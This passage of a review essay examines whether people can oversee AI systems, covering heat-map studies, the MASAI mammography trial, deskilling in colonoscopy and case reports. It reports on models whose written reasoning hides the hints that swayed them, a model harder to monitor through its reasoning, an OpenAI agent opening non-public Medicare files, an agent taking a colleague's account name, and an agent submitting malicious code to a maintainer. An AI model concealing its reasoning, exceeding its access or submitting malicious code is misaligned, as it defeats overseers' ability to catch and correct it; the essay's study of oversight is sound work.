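Newer medical papers often test instead whether specialists find a heat map convincing. *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* had several specialists rate heat maps of retinal scans, and its new method, TRAST, got the highest ratings for plausibility. Such ratings can be misleading. If a network relies on something irrelevant, a faithful map will highlight it and look implausible, while an unfaithful map that always highlights the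 diseased-looking parts of the retina will look convincing. A hospital that chose its explanation method by plausibility could end up with one that hides the faults it wanted to find.

Attribution maps could help reviewers catch errors if they looked different when the network was wrong. *TrustNet*, a paper on detecting strokes in CT scans, reports such a difference. The maps matched the visible damage when the network correctly found a stroke, were diffuse or misplaced when it missed one, and highlighted unimportant regions when it raised a false alarm. But the developers were describing six images whose correct answers they knew. A doctor on duty would have to use the map to judge whether the network was right, and six images can't show whether she could. Radiologists in one of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed found attribution maps of prostate scans hard to interpret.

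### Experiments that add or remove explanations

The 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues remains one of the best tests of whether explanations protect people from a faulty system. It found that biased advice made clinicians less accurate. The researchers randomised 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states and asked them to judge from written cases whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Some then saw predictions alone, and others saw predictions with heat maps as explanations. Each clinician was due to get three predictions from a normal model and three from a deliberately biased one.

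| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points. Heat maps recovered about 2 of those points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, but even a gain of 7 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were with no AI.

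The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the maps showed the models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A machine learning expert might have spotted the bias immediately. The clinicians mostly didn't use this evidence, so more faithful maps alone would not have helped them.

A later review, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), pooled 33 studies in which people chose between set options. People who got AI advice with an explanation did clearly better than people with no help (g = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who got the same kind of advice without an explanation (g = 0.09, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, 7,706 participants). Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the advice. If participants' scores typically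 differ by 10 percentage points, adding an explanation raised them by less than one point.

Even this estimate may be too high. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with the highest. Feature attribution did slightly better than examples or counterfactuals, but Haag found no significant difference between the types. His result doesn't cover training, because he left out studies that gave explanations only after the task to help people learn.

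Haag's comparison is a better guide to what an explanation adds than a larger review that seems at first to disagree with it. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine results from 420 papers on generative AI. People gained more from working with AI in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. However, the gain is measured against people working alone, and the finding rests on comparing different experiments. The systems that gave explanations may have been better systems, or their tasks may have suited AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

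An explanation can also raise reviewers' average accuracy without making them better at spotting errors. Suppose reviewers choose between two options, the system is right 80% of the time, and an explanation makes them 5 percentage points more likely to accept any output, right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by 4 points because they accept more right outputs and falls by 1 because they accept more wrong ones, for a net gain of 3 points. To find out whether an explanation helps with oversight, researchers have to look separately at the cases where the system is wrong.

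Of the 51 imaging studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 33 directly measured trust, and 24 of those found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong outputs. Two found that they did, two found that they made matters worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two negative studies, clinicians accepted 86% of the outputs that the researchers knew to be wrong. In the other, more detailed explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy. Most of the 51 studies were small and at high risk of bias, so these counts are rough. Still, they suggest that explanations increase trust much more reliably than they protect clinicians from wrong outputs.

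One of the more reliable studies in that review separated the effect of the advice from that of the explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%. The last increase was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from looking at the scans again, because everyone went through the stages in the same order.

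Some results are more favourable. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its participants saw only correct advice, so it can't show whether they would have caught an error. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, in which people without medical training interpreted radiology reports, provides better evidence. In some tasks where both the reader and the AI had been wrong, readers moved to the correct answer after seeing the explanation of the AI's wrong one. None of the dermatologists who used CORA did this. Perhaps the explanation drew lay readers' attention to words in the report that they had skipped, whereas the dermatologists lacked knowledge that highlighting couldn't supply. If so, explanations may help most when reviewers have overlooked evidence they already have.

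### When a language model gives its own reasons

A large language model can write out its reasoning, which researchers call a *chain of thought*, before it answers. The model produces this text one word at a time, as it does all its output, and nothing in that process ensures that the text lists what determined the answer. The text still looks like the explanation people wanted, because it is in plain language and comes from the system itself.

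Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting hints. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result that models trained to reason at length disclosed their use of such hints less than 20% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a study by the AI company Anthropic in which the rate was as low as 25% for some kinds of hint. The models in that study included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which are now well behind the best models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites research that found models trained to reason are more faithful than others, but that research tested only hints that invite the model to agree with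 someone.

A model's written reasoning can also include steps that had no effect on its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* mentions research on the internal activity of models that settled on an answer early but kept writing as if still working it out. Other researchers cut a chain of thought short or insert a mistake, then check whether the answer changes. They have found that how much the reasoning matters depends on the model and the task. This makes sense, because a model may need its written steps for a long calculation but not for a question it can answer at once.

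A pharmacist might see even less than this, because many systems keep the chain of thought separate from the answer they show to users. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports earlier evidence from 12 models that the two differ in how often they acknowledge a hint. The justification on her screen may therefore omit something that appeared in the chain of thought.

AI companies use software to check their models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. This requires *monitorability*, which means that a reader can tell from the reasoning what the model is doing. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor this way than its earlier models, as Gizmodo noted from the model's safety documentation. OpenAI said that the evidence came largely from adversarial tests, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break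 safety restrictions. It also said that it was taking the trend seriously and still investigating. OpenAI was testing its own model, but it had little reason to exaggerate a weakness.

Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried more about what might follow Astra than about Astra itself. They said OpenAI's design choice could encourage other companies to go further, until people could no longer read models' reasoning at all. Overseeing AI by reading its reasoning therefore depends on a readability that developers could lose, or give up for better performance.

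A reviewer can still use written reasoning if she treats it as an argument to be checked. When a system gives kidney failure as its reason for stopping a drug, the pharmacist can look up the patient's kidney results. If they are normal, she has found an error, whether or not kidney failure was the model's real reason. If they are abnormal, she knows that the decision has some support, but not that the model considered everything important.

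### Looking inside the model

If a model's own account of its reasoning is unreliable, researchers can try to read its internal activity directly. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called VERITAS. For each word of the reasoning, it uses a mathematical projection to turn the activity of each layer into words. The resulting record shows which ideas emerge, how they pass from layer to layer and whether they appear in the text. A second program, trained on features of these records, then judges whether the reasoning is faithful. Wang and colleagues report that the method works across different datasets and types of model.

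A tool like this would warn the pharmacist about problems in the model's reasoning, not errors in its answer. A model can reason faithfully from a wrong assumption, or give a false account of how it reached a correct list. She would also need to know how often the tool gives false alarms. The method requires access to the model's inner workings, which a hospital that rents a commercial system over the internet doesn't normally have.

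Wang and colleagues tested how well their method detects unfaithful reasoning, which doesn't show whether it helps people catch wrong answers. For now, these methods are more useful to developers and auditors, who have the access and time to follow up on a warning.

### What to give reviewers instead

Knowing when the system fails may help reviewers catch errors more than explanations do, though explanations may be worth having for other reasons, such as letting a rejected applicant contest a decision. Faas and colleagues' participants mostly tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for errors based on what the AI was good and bad at. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of information with people who predicted incomes with an AI system's help. Information about the AI's performance improved their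 predictions, and information about its strengths and weaknesses brought their trust closer to the level the system warranted.

A confidence score can help reviewers decide, case by case, which outputs to check. The score must be *calibrated*, so that, for example, 90% of the outputs marked "90% sure" are right. It must also vary between outputs. A system that errs 2% of the time and marks every output "98% sure" is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help reviewers choose what to check.

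Suppose the medicines system uses confidence scores to flag 1,000 of its 10,000 lists as doubtful, and these contain 150 of its 200 errors. The pharmacist reviews only the flagged lists. At her usual rates, she corrects 90 of the errors and introduces errors into about 26 of the 850 correct lists, so patients receive about 136 wrong lists. They would receive 200 without her and 374 if she reviewed everything. The scores make her review helpful instead of harmful and save nine-tenths of her time, even though she is no more accurate. But nobody reviews the lists containing the other 50 errors, and the scores may become less accurate when the patients change.

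In experiments by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020), confidence scores helped participants adjust their trust from case to case but did not make their final decisions more accurate. Someone who rightly distrusts an output still has to find a better answer. Cau and Spano compared types of explanation in loan approval and the screening of job candidates, and found that the AI's confidence was the strongest predictor of accuracy and over-reliance in their analysis. People may therefore find it especially hard to reject a wrong answer when the AI's confidence is high.

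Both imaging studies in which explanations improved safety used explanations designed for that purpose. They were meant to make clinicians question the output, whereas most explanations support it. One study made the advice harder to accept without thinking, and the other presented contrasting explanations. Two studies are not many, but the pattern is encouraging.

The most promising explanations are those a reviewer can check with less effort than doing the task herself. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested this with 731 people who solved mazes with a simulated AI's help. Explanations made participants less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. When checking an explanation took as much work as solving the maze, it helped little. This may be why heat maps have been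 disappointing. A radiologist can see that the network's answer was based on a lump, but she has to assess the lump herself to know whether the answer was right.

Sources, measurements and test results are easier to check, but they help only if the reviewer checks them. The dermatologists' experience with CORA suggests that a citation can mislead a reviewer who wrongly thinks it supports the advice. Showing the exact sentence that is supposed to support the advice next to the patient's results would help. No such sentence exists for a forecast that a cancer will return within five years, so the doctor can judge it only by how often the system's earlier forecasts for similar patients came true.

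## Oversight in deployed systems: field studies and case reports

Breast-screening programmes are a good place to find out whether oversight works outside the laboratory, when reviewers have real patients and a queue of work. Many of the cancers that radiologists miss are found before the next screening appointment, so the programmes routinely keep the kind of record a doctor needs to judge an opaque system.

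### The Swedish mammography trial

The most favourable evidence comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram and breast radiologists are in short supply. From April 2021 to December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites either to this double reading or to a procedure that used an AI system called Transpara. In the AI procedure, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.

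The radiologists could see the score while they read the images. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists had instructions to read the images before turning on the marks. Whatever the score, a radiologist decided whether to recall the woman for further tests, and could first refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists reviewed it.

The trial's main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of the last one, in women whose screening found nothing. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and a radiologist could have seen some of them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The table combines them with the earlier results on detection and workload, and with the interval cancer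 counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

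With AI, the radiologists found 29% more cancers in 44% fewer readings and recalled only seven more healthy women. There were also 12% fewer interval cancers, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to call the AI procedure no worse than double reading if the upper end of that interval was below 20% more, and it was just below.

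The trial did not measure deaths, and it does not show how much the extra detection helped the women. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the following two years. Some of the extra cancers must therefore have been growing slowly enough that they would otherwise have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the mildest form of cancer confined to the milk ducts, which is evidence against much overtreatment, but 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were of the lowest grade.

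### What the radiologists contributed

The trial compared two complete procedures and had no group in which Transpara worked alone, so it can't directly show what the radiologists' review added. But its figures offer some indirect evidence. Transpara flagged 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and the radiologists were told to recall all these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them and decided against recalling the other 400 or so.

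If the radiologists had been wrong about many of these women, some of the missed cancers should have appeared as interval cancers. The whole AI group had only 82 interval cancers. Even if all 82 were in women whose flags the radiologists rejected, about four in five rejections would have been right, judging by two years of follow-up. The true share is probably higher, though slow-growing cancers could have gone unnoticed for longer. The radiologists overrode the system often, against a standing instruction, and were mostly right. They could not follow Transpara's calculations, but they could see the same images and were experts at reading them.

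The radiologists could also use the score to set their decision thresholds, in the signal detection sense. Hernström and colleagues say they wanted to create a "beneficial bias". Because cancer is rare among low-scoring examinations, a radiologist should demand more evidence before recalling a woman with a low score, and less for a woman with a high one. This puts automation bias to good use, but it has the same weakness. If Transpara gives a low score to a cancer, the only radiologist who will see the images has a reason to be less vigilant.

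The results may show this problem. Radiologists using AI found more cancers of most types, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. The numbers are too small to rule out chance, and Hernström and colleagues note that an earlier study did not find lower AI scores for these cancers. A programme that adopts the procedure should still count missed cancers by type, since a rise in total detection could hide a fall for one type.

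The radiologists may also have learned how to use the system. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, detection in the first 80,033 women was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. By the end of the trial, the rates were 6.4 with AI and 5.0 without. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the system and came to trust it more as they learned the outcomes of the women they had recalled. If so, they received feedback that most laboratory experiments leave out, though only for the women they recalled.

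In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Barcelona breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine. The radiologists also had moderate to high experience. Eleven of the 16 read more than 5,000 examinations a year, and all but two had been reading them for over five years. They had therefore learned to read mammograms without AI, and they continued to do so during the trial, where they rolled a die before each session to decide which of the two groups they would read.

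### Whether automation wears away the skill to oversee it

Radiologists who start work after a programme has adopted AI will not have that experience. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, described the same problem in chemical plants, power stations and aircraft. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave an operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over a failing plant requires more skill than running a healthy one, but watching gives an operator less practice than running the plant by hand. She also knows less about the plant's current state, so she needs time to work out what is happening before she can safely intervene.

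Bainbridge thought people were poorly suited to monitoring automated systems. Laboratory research had shown that even motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display where very little happens. And if engineers introduced a computer because it makes decisions better or faster than the operator, the operator can't check those decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

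The argument implies that oversight can look more effective in a newly automated plant than it will be later. The first operators used to run the plant by hand, so they have skills that the next generation won't learn from the automated job. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. Branda and Ciccozzi make a similar argument about AI in the life sciences in *The comfort of automation*, but they offer no new data.

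*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) may be the first study to measure this effect among doctors using AI. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software into routine work, and looked only at colonoscopies the doctors performed without it. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, according to The Decoder.

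HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news service, reports that endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before the centres adopted AI, and in 22.4% of 648 colonoscopies performed without AI afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. If the effect is real, these doctors missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

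That interval accounts only for chance. Because every centre went from working without AI to working with it, anything else that changed over the same months could have caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture, or the endoscopists may have been busier. A comparison with centres that never adopted AI would have helped, but the study had none. Budzyń, Romańczyk and their colleague Yuichi Mori later wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and that trials must now establish whether the effect is real.

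Their comment was a reply to several letters in the same journal. In one, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more benign interpretation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as making sure the camera reaches every fold of the bowel. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the skills staff need if the tool is unavailable or wrong. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cite an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. Levartovsky and Kopylov think doctors wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically.

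A change in where doctors look would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill, but it matters just as much while it lasts. An endoscopist needs to be good at finding adenomas herself to catch one that the software failed to mark, and a nurse needs to be good at recognizing sepsis to catch it when no alarm sounds. Reviewing what a system flags and noticing what it misses are separate skills, and routine use of the system gives practice mainly in the first.

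### A second study that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Mori worked on both studies, so their different results don't come from competing research groups. The table shows how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

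| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced endoscopists while they had it. After it was removed, neither group did significantly better or worse than before it was introduced. The less experienced group's rate appeared to rise from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which endoscopist had performed each colonoscopy. The three who had found polyps least often at the start each performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, so their colleagues' higher rates counted for more in the average.

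The Norwegian study by Pedersen and colleagues weakens the case for a large loss of skill, but it doesn't refute a smaller one. Experienced endoscopists' odds of finding a polyp after AI was introduced were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, so a moderate loss is compatible with both studies. The Norwegian study counted polyps of 5 millimetres or more, which are easier to see than the smallest adenomas included in the Polish study. A doctor whose attention has slipped would probably miss the small ones first. Neither study had a comparison group.

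*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a smaller Polish study of six endoscopists, reports better results from those who had trained with AI. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that software could teach beginners by pointing out what they have overlooked, at least if they search for themselves first.

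Loss of skill could also bias the randomised trials. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if AI makes doctors worse at working without it, the unaided group in a trial will do worse than it would have before AI arrived, and AI will look more helpful than it is. This could have happened in MASAI, where the same radiologists read for both groups. Nobody has shown that it did, and the radiologists' regular unaided sessions may have protected their skills. A simple check would be to compare detection in the control group with detection at the same sites before the trial.

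Hospitals can take precautions before better studies are available. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on a simulator. A hospital that followed this advice would lose some of the benefit of its AI system, but it would find out early if its staff were losing the ability to work without it.

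### Screeners who disregarded wrong scores

An older study from the American child-welfare system shows experienced staff resisting errors in a deployed tool. Call screeners at a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect the county should investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that uses administrative records to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 20, the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. For the highest scores, screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

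For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to calculate some of its inputs wrongly, so the screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. This gave researchers a set of known errors that the screeners didn't know about, which experimenters would otherwise have to create. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the tool should have shown for each call and compared that with what the screeners did.

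The screeners changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they weren't ignoring it. But they followed it less often when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In signal detection terms, they were sensitive to the tool's errors, unlike the hiring and banking professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

The difference probably lies in what the screeners knew. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records themselves, so they had evidence independent of the score. Their own judgment protected families from faulty scores whether or not they realised a score was wrong. A screener who formed her own view of the family would have disagreed with a badly wrong score more often than with a correct one, as the dermatologists did when they already knew the right answer.

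The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. De-Arteaga and colleagues used the corrected score as their standard, but a corrected score can still be a poor guide to whether a child is in danger. The errors also came from faulty inputs, which the family's records would contradict, whereas the records might not reveal a flaw in the tool itself. For example, the tool might overrate the risk to poor children because their families use more public services and so appear in more records. A screener who checked those records would find that they supported the score.

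Later research on the same hotline suggests that screeners could partly correct for a problem of that kind. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, compared four years of decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the tool automatically. The gap between Black and white children's investigation rates would have been 20%, but the screeners' decisions reduced it to 9%. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean more accurate decisions, and the study's results on accuracy were more complicated.

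### How organisations supervise AI agents

A screener can compare a single score with the rest of a file, but an AI agent may take dozens of actions before it delivers anything. To find out how organisations deal with this, Melissa Pan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and carried out 20 detailed case studies for *Measuring Agents in Production*. They found that 68% of the agents in use run for at most ten steps (rounds of activity, such as searching a database and reading the result) before a person has to intervene. They also found that 74% of the teams rely mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work.

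These organisations mostly keep control by tightly restricting their agents. Pan and colleagues describe the typical design as simple and controllable, and report reliability as the developers' biggest challenge. This is some evidence that businesses with money at stake don't trust agents to run unattended for long. It doesn't show whether the people who step in catch the errors, because Pan and colleagues asked about designs and practices and did not plant errors to see who noticed. Their respondents were also agent builders who chose to answer a survey. Agents have improved since 2025, and some teams will have raised the limit.

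*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* analyzes 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents on benchmark tasks. In the median run, the error that led to failure occurred 18% of the way through, but it usually became visible much later. In one run in a simulated company, an agent was supposed to ask a colleague a question. Instead, it changed its own account name to the colleague's, sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer.

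In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A human supervisor could therefore often have found the problem in time by reading the log of what the agent did and not just the agent's summary. However, an AI model classified the runs, all of them were failures, and none came from a deployed product. The percentages can help supervisors decide where to look, but they don't measure how often deployed agents fail.

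### Three cases and who could have stepped in

Field studies seldom isolate causes. Even in MASAI, a randomized trial, nobody can separate the effect of the score from that of the marks on the images. Case reports can't give rates, but they can show in detail who had a chance to stop a harmful outcome and whether that person had the means to do so.

#### Insurance claims at about a second each

In March 2023 Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported on the American health insurer Cigna for ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment and had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx compared the test or treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis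 and set aside claims where the two didn't match Cigna's list. People had several chances to prevent a wrong refusal:

- Before any claim arrived, the staff who drew up the list decided which tests were acceptable for which conditions. A mistake here would affect every patient with that condition.
- After the program had set a claim aside, one of Cigna's doctors could open the patient's file before signing the refusal. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing off 50 claims at once took about ten seconds.
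- After the refusal, the patient could appeal. For one type of test, Cigna had expected only about 5% of patients to do so.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, fairly cheap procedures, and that the review happens after treatment, so no patient was denied care. It has also said that the program matches codes and doesn't use artificial intelligence. The point about care is fair, but patients may still be billed if their insurer won't pay.

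If Cigna is right about the technology, the obstacle was time rather than opacity, since anyone with access could have read the list. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. At two minutes each, they would have taken 10,000 hours. The doctors had the authority to disagree with the program, and some may have been excellent at judging claims, but they couldn't have read a file in 1.2 seconds. Replacing PxDx with a neural network, whether opaque or readable, would have made no difference to a review of this kind.

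The case also shows how a low number of overrides can mislead a manager into thinking a program is accurate. Doctors would also almost never override the program if they weren't checking its output. The manager could have seen which explanation was more likely from the average time per case, which most computer systems already record.

#### Medicare files in Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The report to the Australian government came on 10 September, 84 days later. The people who could have acted changed over that time:

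- Before 18 June, OpenAI could decide what the agent was able to reach and which actions needed a person's approval.
- On 18 June, someone watching the agent's actions could have stopped it, as could any safeguard on the files themselves. Neither did so before the agent opened them.
- From then until 10 September, OpenAI could look for the event in its own records. The Australian government could respond only to what its own monitoring might have picked up.
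- After 10 September, the government could investigate, but it could no longer prevent anyone from having seen the files.

Definitions of human oversight usually concern the person supervising the system. In this case, those with the most to lose were patients and a government agency, who had no part in running the agent and depended on someone else to notice the event and tell them. An organisation can monitor its agent closely and still leave outsiders unprotected if it doesn't warn them promptly.

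The dates alone don't show whether OpenAI noticed the event in June and failed to report it promptly, or noticed it only in September because its monitoring failed. The first failure calls for a reporting deadline and the second for better detection.

#### The maintainer who said no

In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a software maintainer rejected malicious code from an AI agent. A maintainer decides which changes go into a shared piece of software. Other people can propose a change, but it has no effect on the software's users until a maintainer accepts it. This arrangement divides the opportunities to intervene quite differently from the Medicare case:

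- Before the agent produced the code, the institute could limit what the agent was able to do.
- Once the code reached the maintainer, a single refusal was enough to keep it out.
- If the maintainer had accepted it, the software's users would have had to discover the problem for themselves and remove it, perhaps after it had spread to many computers.

The maintainer was fully in the loop, with a decision to make before any harm could occur. They didn't need to understand the agent, because they could read the code. Refusing was also easy, and even doing nothing would have kept the code out, whereas the security guard, the sepsis nurse and the Cigna doctor each had to do something extra to prevent an error. Organisations can't always require approval first, since a patient with sepsis can't wait for someone to approve treatment. Where delay is safe, though, requiring approval makes inattention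 much less dangerous.

A single rejection doesn't show how often maintainers would catch an attack, or even that they can recognise one, because they also turn down proposals for reasons such as poor style and lack of interest. In the laboratory, people checking an agent's code fixed only 28% to 51% of the silent defects, and those defects weren't disguised on purpose. Many maintainers are also volunteers with little time. An agent can produce another proposal in minutes, and a maintainer who faced hundreds of them a week would have to either let a long queue build up or make reviews as brief as those at Cigna.

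## Biotechnology: where people can still check the machine

People in biotechnology can often check an AI system's results without understanding how it reached them, even though *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?* singles out the field as one where oversight is in doubt. A software maintainer can read an AI agent's code before accepting it, but a biologist usually can't tell whether an AI-generated DNA sequence will work by reading it. She can, however, make the molecule and measure what it does.

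### One project, step by step

Suppose a small company wants an enzyme that removes grease from clothes in cold water. Biologists usually work in a cycle: they design candidate proteins, build them, test them, and use the results to design better ones. An AI system can contribute at every step, and in an automated laboratory it can run the whole cycle with little human help.

| Step | What the AI system may choose | What a person can see | What people can still stop | What nobody can undo |
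|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Which sequences to propose and how to rank them | Strings of letters, predicted shapes, scores | Everything, since the proposals are only text | Copies of the file that others have made |
| Build | Which designs to make, and how much of each | The order, the customer, the result of the supplier's checks | The order, until the DNA leaves the supplier | The supplier's loss of control after delivery |
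| Test | The conditions of each experiment | Measurements and control samples | Further tests and larger batches | An infection or escape, if containment fails |
| Learn | How to interpret the results and what to try next | The data and the AI system's written reasons | The next round and the sale of a product | Published knowledge, and effects of a product already in use |

An enzyme that exists only as text can't hurt anyone until somebody pays for the DNA, makes the enzyme and puts it to use, and the company can stop at any of these points by doing nothing. For a detergent enzyme, the irreversible step comes late, when customers start using it. It could come much earlier for a microbe that reproduces, because a single escape during testing might be impossible to reverse.

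### Why nobody can judge a sequence by reading it

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. A gene is a stretch of DNA that encodes such a chain. One type of AI model learns by guessing hidden amino acids in millions of natural proteins, and can then write new sequences. Genome models learn to predict the next letter of DNA over long stretches, so they can propose genes together with the DNA that switches them on and off.

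Other methods begin with the protein's shape. One model turns a random cloud of points into a plausible backbone, a second proposes amino acids that should fold into it, and a third predicts how the chain will fold. The user can then discard designs whose predicted shape doesn't match the backbone.

The company's biologist might receive 300 sequences, each 200 letters long. She may recognise a pattern that many grease-cutting enzymes share, but the effect of each letter depends on which others lie next to it after the protein folds, and those may be far from it in the chain. Changing one letter can ruin an enzyme, though some enzymes may still work with half their letters changed. Comparing designs with natural proteins helps less as the designs become more original. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes a DNA-cutting enzyme that Doudna's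 team designed with AI. The enzyme is unlike anything in nature, and the team learned from tests that it worked.

### The assay as a check

An *assay* is a laboratory test that measures a chosen property. The company could put each enzyme in a small well of cold water with a fat that releases a dye when something breaks it down. If the water changes colour, the enzyme probably works, whether it came from an opaque model or another source.

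Biologists relied on such checks long before current AI models. *Teaching AI to Invent Enzymes Nature Never Imagined* describes directed evolution, in which biologists repeatedly mutate a protein and screen the results, without needing to know why the best mutant is better. The method requires a starting protein with at least a trace of the desired activity, and AI design can supply one for reactions that no natural enzyme performs.

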